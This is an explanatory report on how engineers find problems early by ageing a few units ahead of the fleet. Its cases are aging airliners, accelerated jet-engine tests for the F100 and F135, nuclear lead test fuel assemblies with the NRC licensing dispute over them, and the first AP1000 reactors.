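Congress passed the Aging Aircraft Safety Act in 1991. The FAA rule that implemented it, *Aging Airplane Safety* (2002), required an official inspection of each airliner and its records after its 14th year in service, then at least every seven years. Airlines also had to adopt damage-tolerance inspections. Airlines that split major inspections into packages, as Aloha had, were to agree with their FAA inspector on which package opened the largest part of the aircraft, and might have to open more of it. Of 247 comments on the proposed rule, 131 opposed it and 16 supported it. The FAA lengthened the repeat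 interval from five years to seven to fit airlines' existing schedules.

The accident also led to the FAA's corrosion and repair-assessment programs. In 2002, the FAA went beyond inspecting the early 737 joints and ordered airlines to remove and replace certain areas.

Some discoveries still depended partly on luck. In 1998 a Delta technician working nearby noticed two cracks on a Boeing 727. When mechanics took the joint apart, they found a hidden crack 20 inches long, according to Werfelman. Age-based schedules set when inspectors look, but somebody must still choose the right place and a method that can detect the damage there.

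### Oldest by which measure?

The Aloha aircraft had flown 35,496 hours, which Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* describes as substantial but not excessive. An airliner on six-hour routes would have made only about 5,900 flights in the same time. The two aircraft would be equally old by hours, but Aloha's had pressurized its cabin 15 times as often. Flights are the better measure for cracks in a pressurized fuselage. Hours matter more for wings because they also bend in turbulence throughout a flight.

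Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked. A lightly used aircraft kept near the sea for 25 years may have the worst corrosion in the fleet but far fewer flights and hours than the others. The FAA's 14-year rule covers such an aircraft, but the pickle fork order, which is based on flights, might not require its inspection for years. One aircraft rarely leads the fleet in every kind of exposure, so an operator needs several leaders.

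Operators keep separate records for each aircraft to choose which ones to inspect. Flight and hour counts are enough for many inspections. An air force with load recorders can rank its aircraft by equivalent hours, which adjust flight hours for the loads each aircraft has experienced. A fighter with 3,000 hours of violent manoeuvres may rank above one with 4,000 hours of gentle flying.

Repairs also change the ranking. Once an airline fits a new pickle fork to its most-flown 737, inspecting that aircraft no longer gives early warning of problems with the part in the rest of the fleet. The FAA allows for this in its 2025 order. Where an airline replaced the fitting under certain earlier approvals, the next inspection is due within 30,000 flights of the approval for one group of aircraft and 18,000 for the other, regardless of how many flights the rest of the airframe has made.

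## How are jet engines aged ahead of the fleet?

Flight hours are an even poorer measure of age for a jet engine than for a wing. Hot gas from burning fuel passes through the engine's turbine. The turbine blades heat up and expand when the pilot pushes the throttle forward, then cool and shrink when the pilot pulls it back. Enough of these cycles crack the metal, a process engineers call low-cycle fatigue. Long running at high temperature also weakens the blades until they break under a steady load. In *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, Drewes (1987) compares the engine to a light bulb, which is more likely to burn out when someone flips the switch than during hours of steady light.

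An engine's buyer can badly misjudge how pilots will use it. The US Navy expected pilots to make about 12 throttle changes an hour with the F404, the engine of its F/A-18 fighter. When the Navy flew the planned missions in aircraft and a simulator, pilots made about 110 an hour. The manufacturer cut its life estimates for some hot parts by as much as half, though later tests suggested the damage would be only about half as severe as the manufacturer had feared. These figures come from *Are Management Problems In The Acquisition Of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines Being Corrected?* (1980), a US General Accounting Office audit of seven fighter and attack engines.

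### The F100's first years

Pratt & Whitney built the F100 engine for the Air Force's F-15 fighter. Before full production, an F100 had to run for 150 hours on the ground, 30 of them at conditions equivalent to Mach 2.3. The Air Force reasoned that an engine that survived this would have plenty of margin in easier flying. Dust from the test cell spoiled one attempt in July 1973, a turbine rotor failed 132 hours into the next, and three blades broke in September. The engine passed in October.

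In service, pilots seldom flew that fast. The F-15 was so agile that they developed new tactics, with constant hard throttle movements. Drewes gives the planned and actual use as of November 1979:

| Use over the engine's life | Design requirement | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 3,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time at full power | 525 hours | 235 hours |
| Time at Mach 1.6 or above | 69 hours | 10 hours |
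| Full-throttle cycles | 1,765 | 10,360 (projected) |

The F100 went through almost nine times as many full-throttle cycles per hour of running as its designers had planned for. Some people in the Air Force had seen the danger, and one engineer urged his superiors, without success, to set a cycle requirement for the engine. Yet four months after ordering the F100 in 1970, the same Air Force division ordered a bomber engine with a durability requirement that accounted for damage from thermal cycles.

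By April 1979 the Air Force had bought 1,100 F100 engines and flown them for 250,000 hours. Over five years, GAO counted 547 stalls and stagnations, 47 turbine blade and vane failures, and 60 main fuel pump failures. In a stagnation, the airflow doesn't recover from a stall, and the pilot has to shut the engine down and restart it. Overheating caused three-quarters of the first 54 turbine failures, according to Drewes. A broken blade can fly out through the side of the engine, which was especially worrying in the new F-16, whose single F100 sat just below a fuel tank. When the Air Force ordered an immediate check with flexible borescopes, inspectors rejected 23 percent of the 557 engines they examined.

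The Air Force had in effect tested the F100 on the engines already in its fleet. Developing the engine had cost $457 million, and the Air Force expected to spend another $665 million by 1984 on engineering to correct its problems.

### Leaving out the harmless hours

In an accelerated mission test, engineers combine an aircraft's typical missions into one pattern of throttle movements, then cut most of the idling and gentle cruising. They keep the throttle changes and the time at high power, and run the engine through the shortened pattern repeatedly on a ground stand. Mechanics then take the engine apart and inspect the pieces.

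The acceleration factor is the number of flight hours a test represents divided by the number of hours the test takes. In January 1979 the factor for the F100 was 3.1 on F-15 missions and 2.9 on F-16 missions. It was 2.3 for the TF30 in the F-111 bomber and 2.0 for two attack-aircraft engines, the TF34 and TF41. At a factor of about 3, the F100's 7,830 equivalent flight hours would have taken about 2,600 hours on the test stand.

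These factors apply to damage from throttle cycles and high power. The shortened schedule does much less to speed up wear that builds steadily whenever the engine runs. GAO called the new tests a major step forward but warned that they would miss many failures caused by wear or in-flight manoeuvres, because engineers can rarely reproduce on the ground all the ways an engine interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

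### Flying some engines harder

The Air Force therefore also ran a program called Lead-the-Force. It chose engines from different production blocks, so that the sample would include changes between blocks, and put them in aircraft that flew more than the rest. Its regulations required the lead engines to fly at least twice the fleet average.

F-15s were averaging 20 flying hours a month, and the Air Force set a target of 54 for the lead engines. The lead engines flew about 50 hours a month when they were available. When GAO's auditors included downtime, some of it for the inspections that make a lead engine useful, the average was about 25 hours, only a quarter more than the fleet's.

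Suppose a part fails after 1,000 hours, and lead and ordinary engines enter service on the same day. An ordinary engine reaches 1,000 hours after 50 months. At 54 hours a month, a lead engine gets there in under 19 months, which leaves more than two and a half years to find the cause and replace the part. At 25 hours a month, a lead engine takes 40 months, which leaves ten months.

A lead engine from a later block that enters service two years after the first F100s starts 480 hours behind them. It would catch up in about 14 months at the target rate, but at 25 hours a month it would need eight years. Until then, it could give early warning only of faults new to its own block or to later ones. Officials told GAO that the shortfall left little time between finding a problem in the lead engines and seeing it in the others. Even so, an Air Force official told Congress that the program had put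 the F100 ahead of practically every other engine he could recall in durability testing.

### The Navy's ground tests

The Navy had no comparable flying program for the TF30 engine in its F-14 fighter. Instead, it ran engines through simulated missions on the ground and compared the results with the condition of engines that came in for overhaul. By 1980 its leading test engine had reached 4,200 equivalent hours, while the fleet leader had flown about 1,400. This lead was much larger, in hours, than the F100 program's.

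The test exposed several problems that had not yet appeared in F-14s. The manufacturer's representatives said these seemed similar to problems the Air Force had in 1978 with the TF30s in its F-111s, which had flown longer. The similarity is good evidence that the test stand was reproducing real service failures rather than causing damage itself. It also means that the Air Force's older aircraft were a second source of warning for the Navy.

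But the figure of 4,200 hours depended on the missions the engine was assumed to fly. The Navy gave the manufacturer its first mission profile about a year after development had ended, and a revised profile in 1977 was 7.5 times as severe. If pilots later flew harder than the revised profile assumed, the test engine's real lead would shrink. Finding problems early also didn't mean they were repaired promptly. The Navy had approved the TF30 for production in 1971 with known durability problems unsolved, and it planned to spend $552 million between 1982 and 1986 fitting about 33 improvements to some 1,000 engines.

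The Navy tried to age F404 engines before many were in service. It assigned one of its 11 F/A-18 test aircraft to fly 1,000 hours of hard use, equivalent to four years of ordinary service. The flights were due to finish in early 1982, when the manufacturer expected to have built less than 4 percent of the production engines.

### Using tests to extend an engine's life

The Air Force later used accelerated tests to decide how much longer it could run engines between overhauls. From October 2009 to September 2010, the Arnold test complex in Tennessee ran an improved F100, the F100-PW-229, for 2,001 hours. Lorenz, in *Longest-running jet engine test at AEDC is complete*, reports that the test used 2.9 million gallons of fuel and completed 6,000 "total accumulated cycles", a count that combines engine starts with damaging throttle movements. The result supported raising the overhaul limit from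 4,300 cycles to 6,000, which would spare more than 350 engines one major overhaul each over their lifetimes.

A similar test of the older F100-PW-220 raised the engine's limit from 4,000 cycles to 5,000. Ortiz (2014) reports in *AEDC's accelerated mission test provides savings for the U.S. Air Force* that the program cost $17.5 million and is expected to save more than $100 million by 2045.

In both cases the new limit equalled the number of cycles that the test engine had completed. For airframes, the Air Force usually divided the tested life by a scatter factor of four, which would have reduced 6,000 tested cycles to a limit of 1,500. The engine limit is less risky than it seems because mechanics open the engine at each overhaul and can replace worn parts. But if the test wears the engine less than service does, the whole fleet will run longer than it should.

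Some tests at Arnold come closer to flight conditions by using compressors to feed the engine hotter, denser air. Hicks's *Half-century of AEDC support for F100 engine approaches* calls these RAM tests, which add stress that an engine doesn't experience in ordinary ground-level air.

### The F135

Pratt & Whitney's F135 powers the single-engine F-35 fighter. An early test of 2,600 cycles at Arnold finished a month ahead of an optimistic schedule. A longer test then put an F135 through 5,210 cycles, equivalent to more than seven years of operation, in 235 days. This aged the engine about 11 times as fast as in service, far above the factors of 2 or 3 in GAO's audit. Such speed is possible because an engine on a stand can run for most of the day, while a fighter is parked most of the time. In Ortiz's *AEDC testing benefits future of F-35 fleet*, a Pratt & Whitney vice president said the results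 gave "confidence in the robustness of this engine's design". The fan and compressor later completed a test of 9,400 cycles, or about 14 years of use, which ran from August 2014 to October 2017 according to ExecutiveBiz's *Pratt and Whitney Demonstrates F135 Engine Cold Section Full Life* (2017).

Air Force budget documents have continued to list both methods. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Engine Component Improvement Program* (2015) names "Lead the Fleet" flying and accelerated tests as its means of fixing engine problems before they affect operations. HigherGov's *Aircraft Engine Component Improvement Program*, a summary of the fiscal 2026 request, lists the same two methods for the F135. But the summary shows money for the F135 project in only one fiscal year, with none planned for the next two. Funding for the whole program, which covers more than 23 engine models, fell from $131 million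 in 2023 to a requested $53 million in 2026.

Several problems have appeared first in hard-worked F135 engines, but not all of them applied to the fleet. In February 2013, inspectors found a 0.6-inch crack in a turbine blade of a test aircraft, and the Pentagon grounded every F-35. Engineers blamed the unusually long time the engine had spent at high temperature. Lyle reported in *Pentagon lifts F-35 grounding following inspections* that they found no cracks in the other engines.

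That December, part of the first fan stage failed in an accelerated test at 77 percent of its design life. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Test Fault?*, a company executive argued that the part might not have failed early, because some of the testing had been harsher than the contract required. The F-35s kept flying, and Pratt & Whitney was already designing a cheaper replacement for the part.

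In June 2014 the third fan stage of an F-35A broke apart during takeoff, and the pieces tore through a fuel tank and started a fire. The fan blades are meant to rub lightly against a lining, but during manoeuvres several weeks earlier they had rubbed hard enough to reach about 1,900 degrees Fahrenheit, 900 more than engineers had expected. Small cracks formed and grew with each flight. Roulo's *F-35 engine fix coming* describes two remedies for the more than 100 aircraft already in service, either wearing in the lining over a pair of carefully controlled flights or cutting a groove in it beforehand. An engine on a test stand doesn't manoeuvre, so this was the kind of failure that GAO had warned about in 1980. Watching the most-used engines might not have helped either, because at least two of the engines with this fault were not high-time engines, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Fire*.

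### Sand and heat

A coating protects the F135's turbine blades from heat. Pratt & Whitney expected a new version to resist corrosion better, but Informa Markets (2021) reported that it wore away faster in the sandy air of the Persian Gulf. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2022) lists higher running temperatures as another cause. Repairs could not keep up. In 2020 the workshops repaired 30 power modules, the hot central part of the engine, against a plan of 86. By July 2021, 46 F-35s had no working engine, according to The War Zone's *Fifteen Percent Of U.S. Air Force F-35s Don’t Have Working Engines*. Inside Defense reported that Pratt & Whitney had introduced another coating in 2020 and expected to fit it across the fleet by 2030.

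The test results are still useful despite the coating problem. In the year to September 2021, F-35As with the newest version of the engine flew almost 2,000 hours between unscheduled engine removals, about twice the goal. But cycles don't measure exposure to sand. Ortiz's account of the 5,210-cycle test mentions no dust in the air, and a test without dust would reveal little about blades in the Gulf, even with seven years' worth of throttle movements.

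The tests may also have underestimated the heat. The F-35 draws compressed air from its engine to cool its electronics. In 2008 its builder, Lockheed Martin, discovered that the aircraft would need more air than the company had specified. The F135 engine met the original specification, and when Lockheed asked for a redesign in 2013, program officials decided it was too late and accepted faster wear. The program office told Defense Daily that the demand for air and power has since reached nearly double the specified amount and keeps engines from reaching their planned overhaul intervals. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* puts the added lifetime cost at $38 billion, mostly from engine wear.

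Ortiz writes in *AEDC experiences record-breaking accelerated mission test* that engineers simulated the aircraft's heat load in the 2,600-cycle test, but she doesn't give the size of that load. If they used the load in the original specification, each cycle would age an engine in service more than the one on the test stand. Air Force officials also told GAO that pilots were flying the F-35 harder than planned, as they had with the F-15.

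Pratt & Whitney is now redesigning the engine's core. As of July 2026, ground tests were scheduled for late 2027 and flight tests for around 2030, according to *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Set For Key Design Review Next Month* (Wolfe, 2026). The flight tests would come about 22 years after Lockheed discovered the need for more air.

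## How is new nuclear fuel tried in a few assemblies first?

A laboratory can't fully reproduce the conditions in a power reactor, where fuel spends years in intense radiation and hot, fast-flowing water. Fuel makers therefore finish testing a new design by loading a few trial assemblies among the ordinary ones in working power plants.

Most reactor fuel is made of uranium dioxide pellets stacked inside long, sealed tubes of zirconium alloy. The tube, called the cladding, keeps radioactive material out of the cooling water. A filled tube is a fuel rod, and a square bundle of rods is an assembly. Each core in Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia holds 193 assemblies, with 264 fuel rods in each assembly. In pressurized-water reactors like these, empty guide tubes run between the fuel rods, and control rods drop into some of the guide tubes to shut the reactor down.

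The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *ATF In-Reactor Performance Reviews* puts a typical reload at a third of the core. If a utility switched directly to a new design with a generic defect, a third of the core would have it after one refuelling, and the whole core would have it after three or four.

### From the laboratory to a full reload

Before irradiating a new material, researchers measure how it behaves, including under accident conditions. They may also irradiate short pieces in a research reactor. Then a utility loads a few rods or whole assemblies into its own reactor, usually for one to three operating cycles of 18 or 24 months each.

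When the reactor shuts down to refuel, technicians can inspect the trial fuel in the adjacent pool and measure how much it has grown, bent or corroded. They send selected rods to a hot cell, a heavily shielded room where researchers cut up and examine radioactive material by remote control. According to the NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Path for Lead Test Assemblies* (2019), these results are critical for checking the computer models that predict the fuel's behaviour. The manufacturer submits its models and data for approval, and a utility can then apply to load full batches.

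The process can take decades. *Westinghouse-Exelon EnCore® Fuel Lead Test Rod (LTR) Program* (Shah, Romero and colleagues, 2018) traces the history of Westinghouse's ADOPT pellets, which contain small amounts of chromium and aluminium oxide. The first test rods entered a reactor in 1999. After some were removed in 2002, researchers at Studsvik in Sweden sharply raised the power of one segment in a test reactor, and the segment did not fail. By 2018 Westinghouse had delivered more than 2,600 assemblies with these pellets. According to NRC's *Licensing Actions for Accident Tolerant Fuels*, NRC approved the pellets for US use in 2022, which was 23 years after the first test rods entered a reactor.

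### A limited number in gentle positions

The standard US license conditions allow only "a limited number" of lead test assemblies, and only in "nonlimiting" parts of the core. Clifford, in *Accident Tolerant Fuel Lead Test Assemblies*, a set of slides by an NRC adviser, gives four criteria for the number. If every trial assembly misbehaved or failed:

- the plant's instruments and operators could detect the problem and respond;
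- predicted radiation doses after an accident, both off site and in the control room, would stay within legal limits;
- the core would keep a shape that water can cool, and operators could still shut the reactor down safely;
- the new features would not harm the neighbouring fuel or other plant systems.

These criteria limit the damage a bad design could do, but they set no minimum trial size. A trial of 20 rods can easily meet all four and still miss a fault that affects one rod in a thousand. Past trials have ranged from a few rods in one assembly to eight whole assemblies, in cores that hold between 121 and 800 assemblies. The NRC allows larger trials as evidence about the new fuel accumulates.

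A position is nonlimiting if the trial fuel stays further from its safety limits than the ordinary fuel around it, both in normal operation and in accidents. In past programs, utilities capped a trial rod's peak heat output per unit of length at 90 to 95 percent of the core's peak. If the hottest ordinary rod produced 40 kilowatts per metre, the cap for a trial rod would be 36 to 38.

This protects the plant, but it also means the trial fuel is not exposed to the conditions that the hottest rods will face after approval. A rod held to 90 percent of peak power needs about 11 percent longer to reach the same burnup. The utility can provide that time by leaving the rod in for another cycle, but extra time does not make up for a lower temperature. If a defect appears only above 95 percent of peak power, testing more rods at lower power will not reveal it, and it will first appear in a full reload.

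Clifford therefore suggests a harsher trial for fuel that utilities intend to run harder, such as denser pellets that improve a plant's economics. It may be prudent to test this fuel in a more demanding position and run it to its target power and burnup, or beyond. The utility would then need a license amendment, with evidence that the fuel would be reasonably safe there. The operators of Catawba and Millstone both obtained amendments for trials that went beyond their plants' established limits. Millstone's amendment allowed a trial assembly to reach a higher burnup.

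Engineers can also irradiate a rod gently in a power plant and then stress a piece of it in a test reactor, as they did with the ADOPT pellets. That has become harder since the Halden test reactor in Norway closed in 2018. Power Magazine's *Urgency Ramping Up to Commercialize Nuclear Accident Tolerant Fuels by 2025* reported that the US Department of Energy was seeking money to replace Halden's capabilities, including tests of sudden power increases.

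### Control rods that would not go in

Lead test assemblies have helped manufacturers improve corrosion resistance and reduce the number of leaking rods. But one of the more serious generic defects of the 1990s was found in ordinary fuel.

On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault shut down Unit 1 of the South Texas plant from full power. Operators noticed that three control rods had stopped almost 10 centimetres short of the bottom, and a fourth did the same in later tests. NRC's *Bulletin 96-01* (1996) records that all four were in high-burnup assemblies of a standard type, in their third cycle, and does not describe any of these as trial assemblies. The operator's paper, *Experience with incomplete control rod insertion*, attributes the trouble to bowed guide tubes.

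Six weeks later, five control rods failed to insert fully at the Wolf Creek plant. In a later test there, one stopped about 1.4 metres short. The rods were in VANTAGE 5H assemblies. South Texas had only just begun to use a longer version of that design, so the failures in Wolf Creek's older fuel were a warning about South Texas's newest fuel. In February 1996, workers at North Anna struggled to pull two new control rods out of used VANTAGE 5H assemblies, and measurements there showed that friction increased significantly once burnup passed a certain level.

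This defect developed slowly, so a trial assembly could have revealed it only if the assembly reached high burnup before the rest, in a position with a control rod, and somebody then checked how that rod moved. The NRC asked all Westinghouse-designed plants to measure control rod drop times during 1996 and to check after every shutdown that the rods had gone in. Federal Register's *NRC Bulletin 96-01 Supplement 1* (1997) extended the request for action to plants built by Babcock & Wilcox.

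One of those plants was Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania, next to the reactor that partly melted in 1979 but undamaged itself. After a shutdown in September 1999, its staff ran a voluntary test of all 61 control rods. Gellrich (2001) reported in *LER 99-011, Supplement No. 1 Incomplete Control Rod Insertion (IRI)* that one rod stopped with 26 percent of its length still withdrawn and another with about 7 percent. The fuel assemblies around them, a design called Mark-B10, had bent into W and S shapes. Their springs pressed down harder than those of the plant's previous fuel.

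The Crystal River plant in Florida found similar distortion a month later. Both plants ran for 24 months between refuellings, while Babcock & Wilcox plants on 18-month cycles showed no sign of the problem. A trial of the same fuel in an 18-month plant might well have missed it. Fuel performance can depend heavily on the reactor, as the fuel failures at Taishan in China later showed.

Gellrich does not call the Mark-B10 assemblies trial fuel, but Harold Chernoff, an NRC branch chief, wrote in 2018 that lead test assemblies at Three Mile Island 1 had twisted, making some control rods hard to insert and move. His statement appears in an attachment to a public comment by Regez (2018), *Comment on FR Doc# 2018-14121*. Chernoff gave no date for the twisting, so he may have meant the 1999 event or the two demonstration assemblies with new cladding that the plant had permission to load from 1995.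 He also cited South Texas as an example of trouble with new cladding, but the bulletin links that case to burnup.

### The dispute over license amendments

Chernoff raised these cases to oppose a change in how the NRC regulated trials. The standard license condition on fuel is a single paragraph that lists the permitted cladding alloys, requires approved methods of analysis, and, in its last sentence, allows lead test assemblies. If that last sentence stands alone, a utility can load trial fuel with a new cladding based on its own safety evaluation, but if the earlier requirements also apply to test assemblies, it needs a license amendment first.

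NRC's *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Regulatory Path* (2017) answered an industry group that wanted the agency to confirm the positions in Clifford's slides. A fuller draft in May 2018 treated the last sentence as separate. Chernoff refused to approve the draft and argued, in a dissent that Regez attached, that NRC had written the sentence to help utilities repair damaged assemblies, not to let them try new materials. Cladding is a barrier against radioactive release, and he thought combining unapproved fuel with unapproved analysis could significantly reduce the safety margin. He also objected that the public would lose the notice and chance of a hearing that come with an amendment.

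A colleague's paper, included with the dissent, lists 20 amendments for trial fuel or the rules governing it between 1988 and 2007. One of them weakens Chernoff's account of the sentence's origin. In a 1993 evaluation, NRC told the operator of Arkansas Nuclear One that the sentence acknowledged the use of trial assemblies "to test new fuel designs". But the evaluation also relied on approved methods of analysis, which supports Chernoff's other argument.

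NRC replied that past practice had varied. Utilities don't have to report trials that they load without an amendment, so a search of the agency's files would mostly find trials that had one. Approved methods may not exist for a new fuel, because engineers need data from the trial to develop them. Before two trials at Browns Ferry and Shearon Harris, for example, NRC had not approved the formulas that predict when each new fuel would overheat. Utilities would still have to use approved methods to calculate the limits for the whole core.

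NRC's reply to Chernoff is convincing on methods, since a strict rule could block the trials that produce the evidence. It is weaker on openness. NRC said that hearings are appropriate when a trial needs an amendment, which does not address his complaint that fewer trials would need one. Unreported trials also make it harder to count how often new fuel has problems. The agency removed two passages he had criticized and invited public comment, but he still withheld his approval.

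The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sided with Chernoff in comments that Angell (2018) also submitted in *Comment on FR Doc# 2018-14121*. The group pointed out that no figure defined "limited number", so in theory a core could consist of trial fuel except for four ordinary assemblies, as long as those four were closest to their safety limits. Workers might also load a trial assembly in the wrong place and put it under more stress than planned.

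Federal Register's *Letter to the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2019) reports 272 submissions containing about 900 comments. The final guidance, issued in June 2019, kept the option of loading trial assemblies without a license amendment. It sets no maximum number of assemblies but ties the number to the quality of the evidence about them, which would make the group's extreme example hard to justify.

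### Accident-tolerant fuel

The dispute arose because manufacturers were preparing many trials at once. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Congress called for fuel that would better withstand a loss of cooling. Zirconium cladding reacts violently with very hot steam, releasing heat and hydrogen. Manufacturers have tried coating the cladding with chromium, making it from an alloy of iron, chromium and aluminium instead, and changing the pellets. The NRC's *Lead Test Assemblies* lists the US trials, and the agency's licensing record shows how far each idea had progressed by August 2026.

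| New feature | First listed US trial | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coated zirconium cladding | Hatch, 2018 | Westinghouse and Framatome applied for approval of chromium coatings in 2025 and 2026; no evaluation listed |
| Pellets with added oxides | Vogtle and Byron, 2019 | NRC approved several versions between 2015 and 2023 |
| Iron-chromium-aluminium cladding | Hatch, 2018 | Last listed trial fuel came out in 2024; no application for full use listed |
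| Uranium silicide pellets | Byron, 2019 | Westinghouse dropped the idea; last listed trial fuel came out in 2023 |

Some of the pellets with added oxides had gained approval before these trials began, and by 2021 the Brunswick plant in North Carolina had loaded full batches of them. Coated cladding has moved more slowly. In 2021 the Department of Energy still expected to introduce accident-tolerant fuel commercially by 2025, but Westinghouse did not apply for approval of its coating until July 2025.

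Westinghouse's trial at Byron in Illinois began with 20 rods in two assemblies in April 2019. Sixteen had chromium-coated cladding, and four of those also contained ADOPT pellets. The other four held uranium silicide, which contains more uranium by volume and conducts heat better than uranium dioxide. Because laboratory tests had shown that silicide corrodes faster in water above 300 °C, the designers put it in short, separate segments so that a leak would wash out less fuel.

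The first rods came out in autumn 2020, and an initial visual inspection found no degradation. Power Magazine reported that Westinghouse had by then judged silicide not viable after further research, but didn't say whether the Byron rods influenced the decision. NRC later approved more time in the reactor for one of Byron's trial assemblies, which went back in during 2023 to reach a higher burnup. At Vogtle, four Framatome assemblies with coated cladding and modified pellets completed their first 18-month cycle in 2020. NRC lists the plant's trial fuel of both kinds as removed in 2023.

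None of these trials exposes the fuel to the accident it is designed to withstand. Cladding in a pressurized-water reactor normally runs at 300 to 320 °C, while zirconium starts to burn in steam at about 1,200 °C. In a laboratory test described by Shah and colleagues, a tube with a chromium coating on the outside spent 20 minutes in steam at that higher temperature. The bare inner surface grew more than 100 microns of oxide, while the coated surface hardly oxidized. That tube had never been in a reactor, but researchers can repeat such tests in a hot cell on used rods from the trial assemblies, whose coatings have spent years under irradiation.

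## What did the first AP1000 and EPR reactors reveal?

A utility can test new fuel by putting four trial fuel assemblies into a core of 193, but to test a new reactor design it has to build a complete power station, which can take more than ten years. Builders of later plants can learn from this lead unit in two stages. During construction, its builders discover which drawings are wrong and which welds are hard to make. At start-up, its operators measure whether the reactor behaves as its designers calculated. Some faults appear only after years of running, when the next plants may already be half built.

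Two large designs have now gone through this, the American AP1000 and the French-German EPR. Both first produced power in China, in 2018.

### Tests for the first plants only

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool its core after an accident by gravity and natural circulation, without pumps. The company had tested such systems for a smaller design, the AP600. The US certification of the AP1000 added nine special tests in real plants, seven to be done only at the first plant and two at each of the first three. According to the NRC, the tests are meant to measure design features that will not change from plant to plant.

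Sanmen 1 in China ran all nine tests, and Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 repeated the two that had to be done at three plants. Southern Nuclear, which was building Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had planned to run the tests itself, but in August 2018 it began asking the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead. The dates below come from the *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021) by MDEP, a forum of national nuclear regulators.

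| What the test examines | Plants that must run it | When the NRC credited it to Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration of the structures inside the reactor vessel | First | January 2019 |
| Heating of the emergency water tank inside the containment building | First | January 2019 |
| Circulation of hot water through the tanks of emergency coolant above the core | First three | January 2019 |
| Opening of the valves that lower the reactor's pressure in an emergency | First three | October 2019 |
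| Natural circulation through the emergency heat exchanger | First | December 2019 |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | First | December 2019 |
| Effect of a control rod out of line with its group | First | December 2019 |
| Changes of power to follow electricity demand | First | December 2019 |
| Layers of hot and cooler water in the pipe to the pressurizer | First | January 2020 |

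A tank of a given shape should heat up the same way at Sanmen and in Georgia, so one good measurement can serve both. The regulators' guidance still requires every plant to repeat any test that checks manufacturing or installation, in order to catch defects that affect only one plant.

The special tests take time. According to MDEP, the first three AP1000s needed an extra cycle of heating and cooling before fuel loading. JEPIC's *中国：AP1000三門2号機営業運転開始* (2018), a Japanese industry bulletin, gives the time from the start of fuel loading to commercial operation as 149 days at Sanmen 1, 123 at Haiyang 1 and 124 at Sanmen 2. Practice probably explains only part of the shorter times at the later two units, because Sanmen 1 also had to run four tests after fuel loading that the others did not.

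To get credit for the Chinese tests, Southern had to show that its plants matched the Chinese ones and that the test crews had followed comparable quality rules. It also sent two employees to Sanmen 2 to watch some of the testing. MDEP later compared the case with 21 conditions that regulators had agreed on for such transfers. Southern met most of those that applied, but not three:

- no independent panel of experts oversaw the tests of critical safety functions;
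- Westinghouse made no statement on whether later plants could skip the tests;
- nobody considered the experience that Vogtle's operators would lose.

By the time Southern decided to seek credit, the Chinese crews had finished the tests that precede fuel loading, so a panel was no longer possible. The regulators in the group, from China, India and the United States, concluded that Vogtle could be safe without the three conditions. They then proposed making the panel optional, softening the demand for a statement and dropping the condition on operators' experience. This is reasonable for nine tests that all succeeded. A panel would matter more if a first plant produced a borderline result and the owners of later plants wanted to accept it.

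### The AP1000's coolant pumps

Four pumps drive water through each AP1000's core. Westinghouse chose sealed pumps with the motor inside the casing, so they have no shaft seal that could leak. Nobody had built pumps of this kind so large before. The manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, was supposed to put one lead pump through 20 engineering and endurance tests. MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt with AP1000 Reactor Coolant Pumps* (2018) records that Curtiss-Wright first divided the tests between two pumps, so neither went through the whole program. After a later production test, technicians took a pump apart and found damage to the impeller blades and a bearing. They also found pits and heat cracks in the thrust runner, the rotating disc that carries the pump's vertical load.

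Curtiss-Wright had also hoped to use the lead pump in a power plant. In 2012, inspectors from China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) learned that it showed slight wear after 500 hours of running and 553 starts and stops. The manufacturer considered the wear acceptable, but NNSA did not think the result proved that the pump would last 60 years, more than a thousand times as long as it had run.

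The first two pumps for Sanmen passed their qualification tests in June 2012 but later needed repairs. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 pumps China-bound again* (2013) reported that they were on their way back to China in August 2013. Engineers then changed the design again, and in February 2015 NNSA banned deliveries until the manufacturer had completed at least 15 specified tests. The first batch finally left in November 2015, more than seven years after manufacturing began. The lead pumps had revealed serious faults before any reactor depended on them, but the plants were already under construction and had to wait for working pumps.

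Two more surprises came during commissioning. If a pump loses power, its heavy flywheels must keep it turning long enough to keep cooling the core. At Haiyang 1, the pumps failed a test of this. The designer recalculated the pass mark using updated pump data and checked that the accident analysis still held, and the same result then passed. At Sanmen 1, a vibration alarm went off as the pumps sped up. Westinghouse's engineers attributed the alarm to harmless vibration below 10 hertz, and the operator installed a filter to stop such vibration from triggering it. NNSA accepted both explanations. Both may well be right, but moving a pass mark after a failure needs careful checking, and MDEP's lessons include a warning to justify any such change.

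In early 2019 a pump failed at Sanmen 2 during the reactor's first operating cycle. Freebairn (2019), in *US-designed Chinese nuclear reactor forced to shut by pump defect*, reported that the reactor had shut down and was waiting for a replacement from the United States. An NNSA official said the four Chinese AP1000s had otherwise run well.

Fan and Lu (2021), in *Root Cause Analysis of In-Situ AP1000 Reactor Coolant Pump Lock Cup Failure*, traced the pump fault to a small locking part on the lower thrust runner. Water flowing past the part made it resonate, and an existing crack grew until the part broke. The broken part then wore through the thin metal can that keeps water out of the motor. The investigators also found a crack when they simulated the part's installation.

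The resonance came from the design, but the starting crack may have varied from pump to pump. That would explain why the fault appeared in the third AP1000 to operate, even though Sanmen 1 had been running longer. A filter like the one at Sanmen 1 would not have hidden the fault, because all of the locking part's natural frequencies were above 150 hertz.

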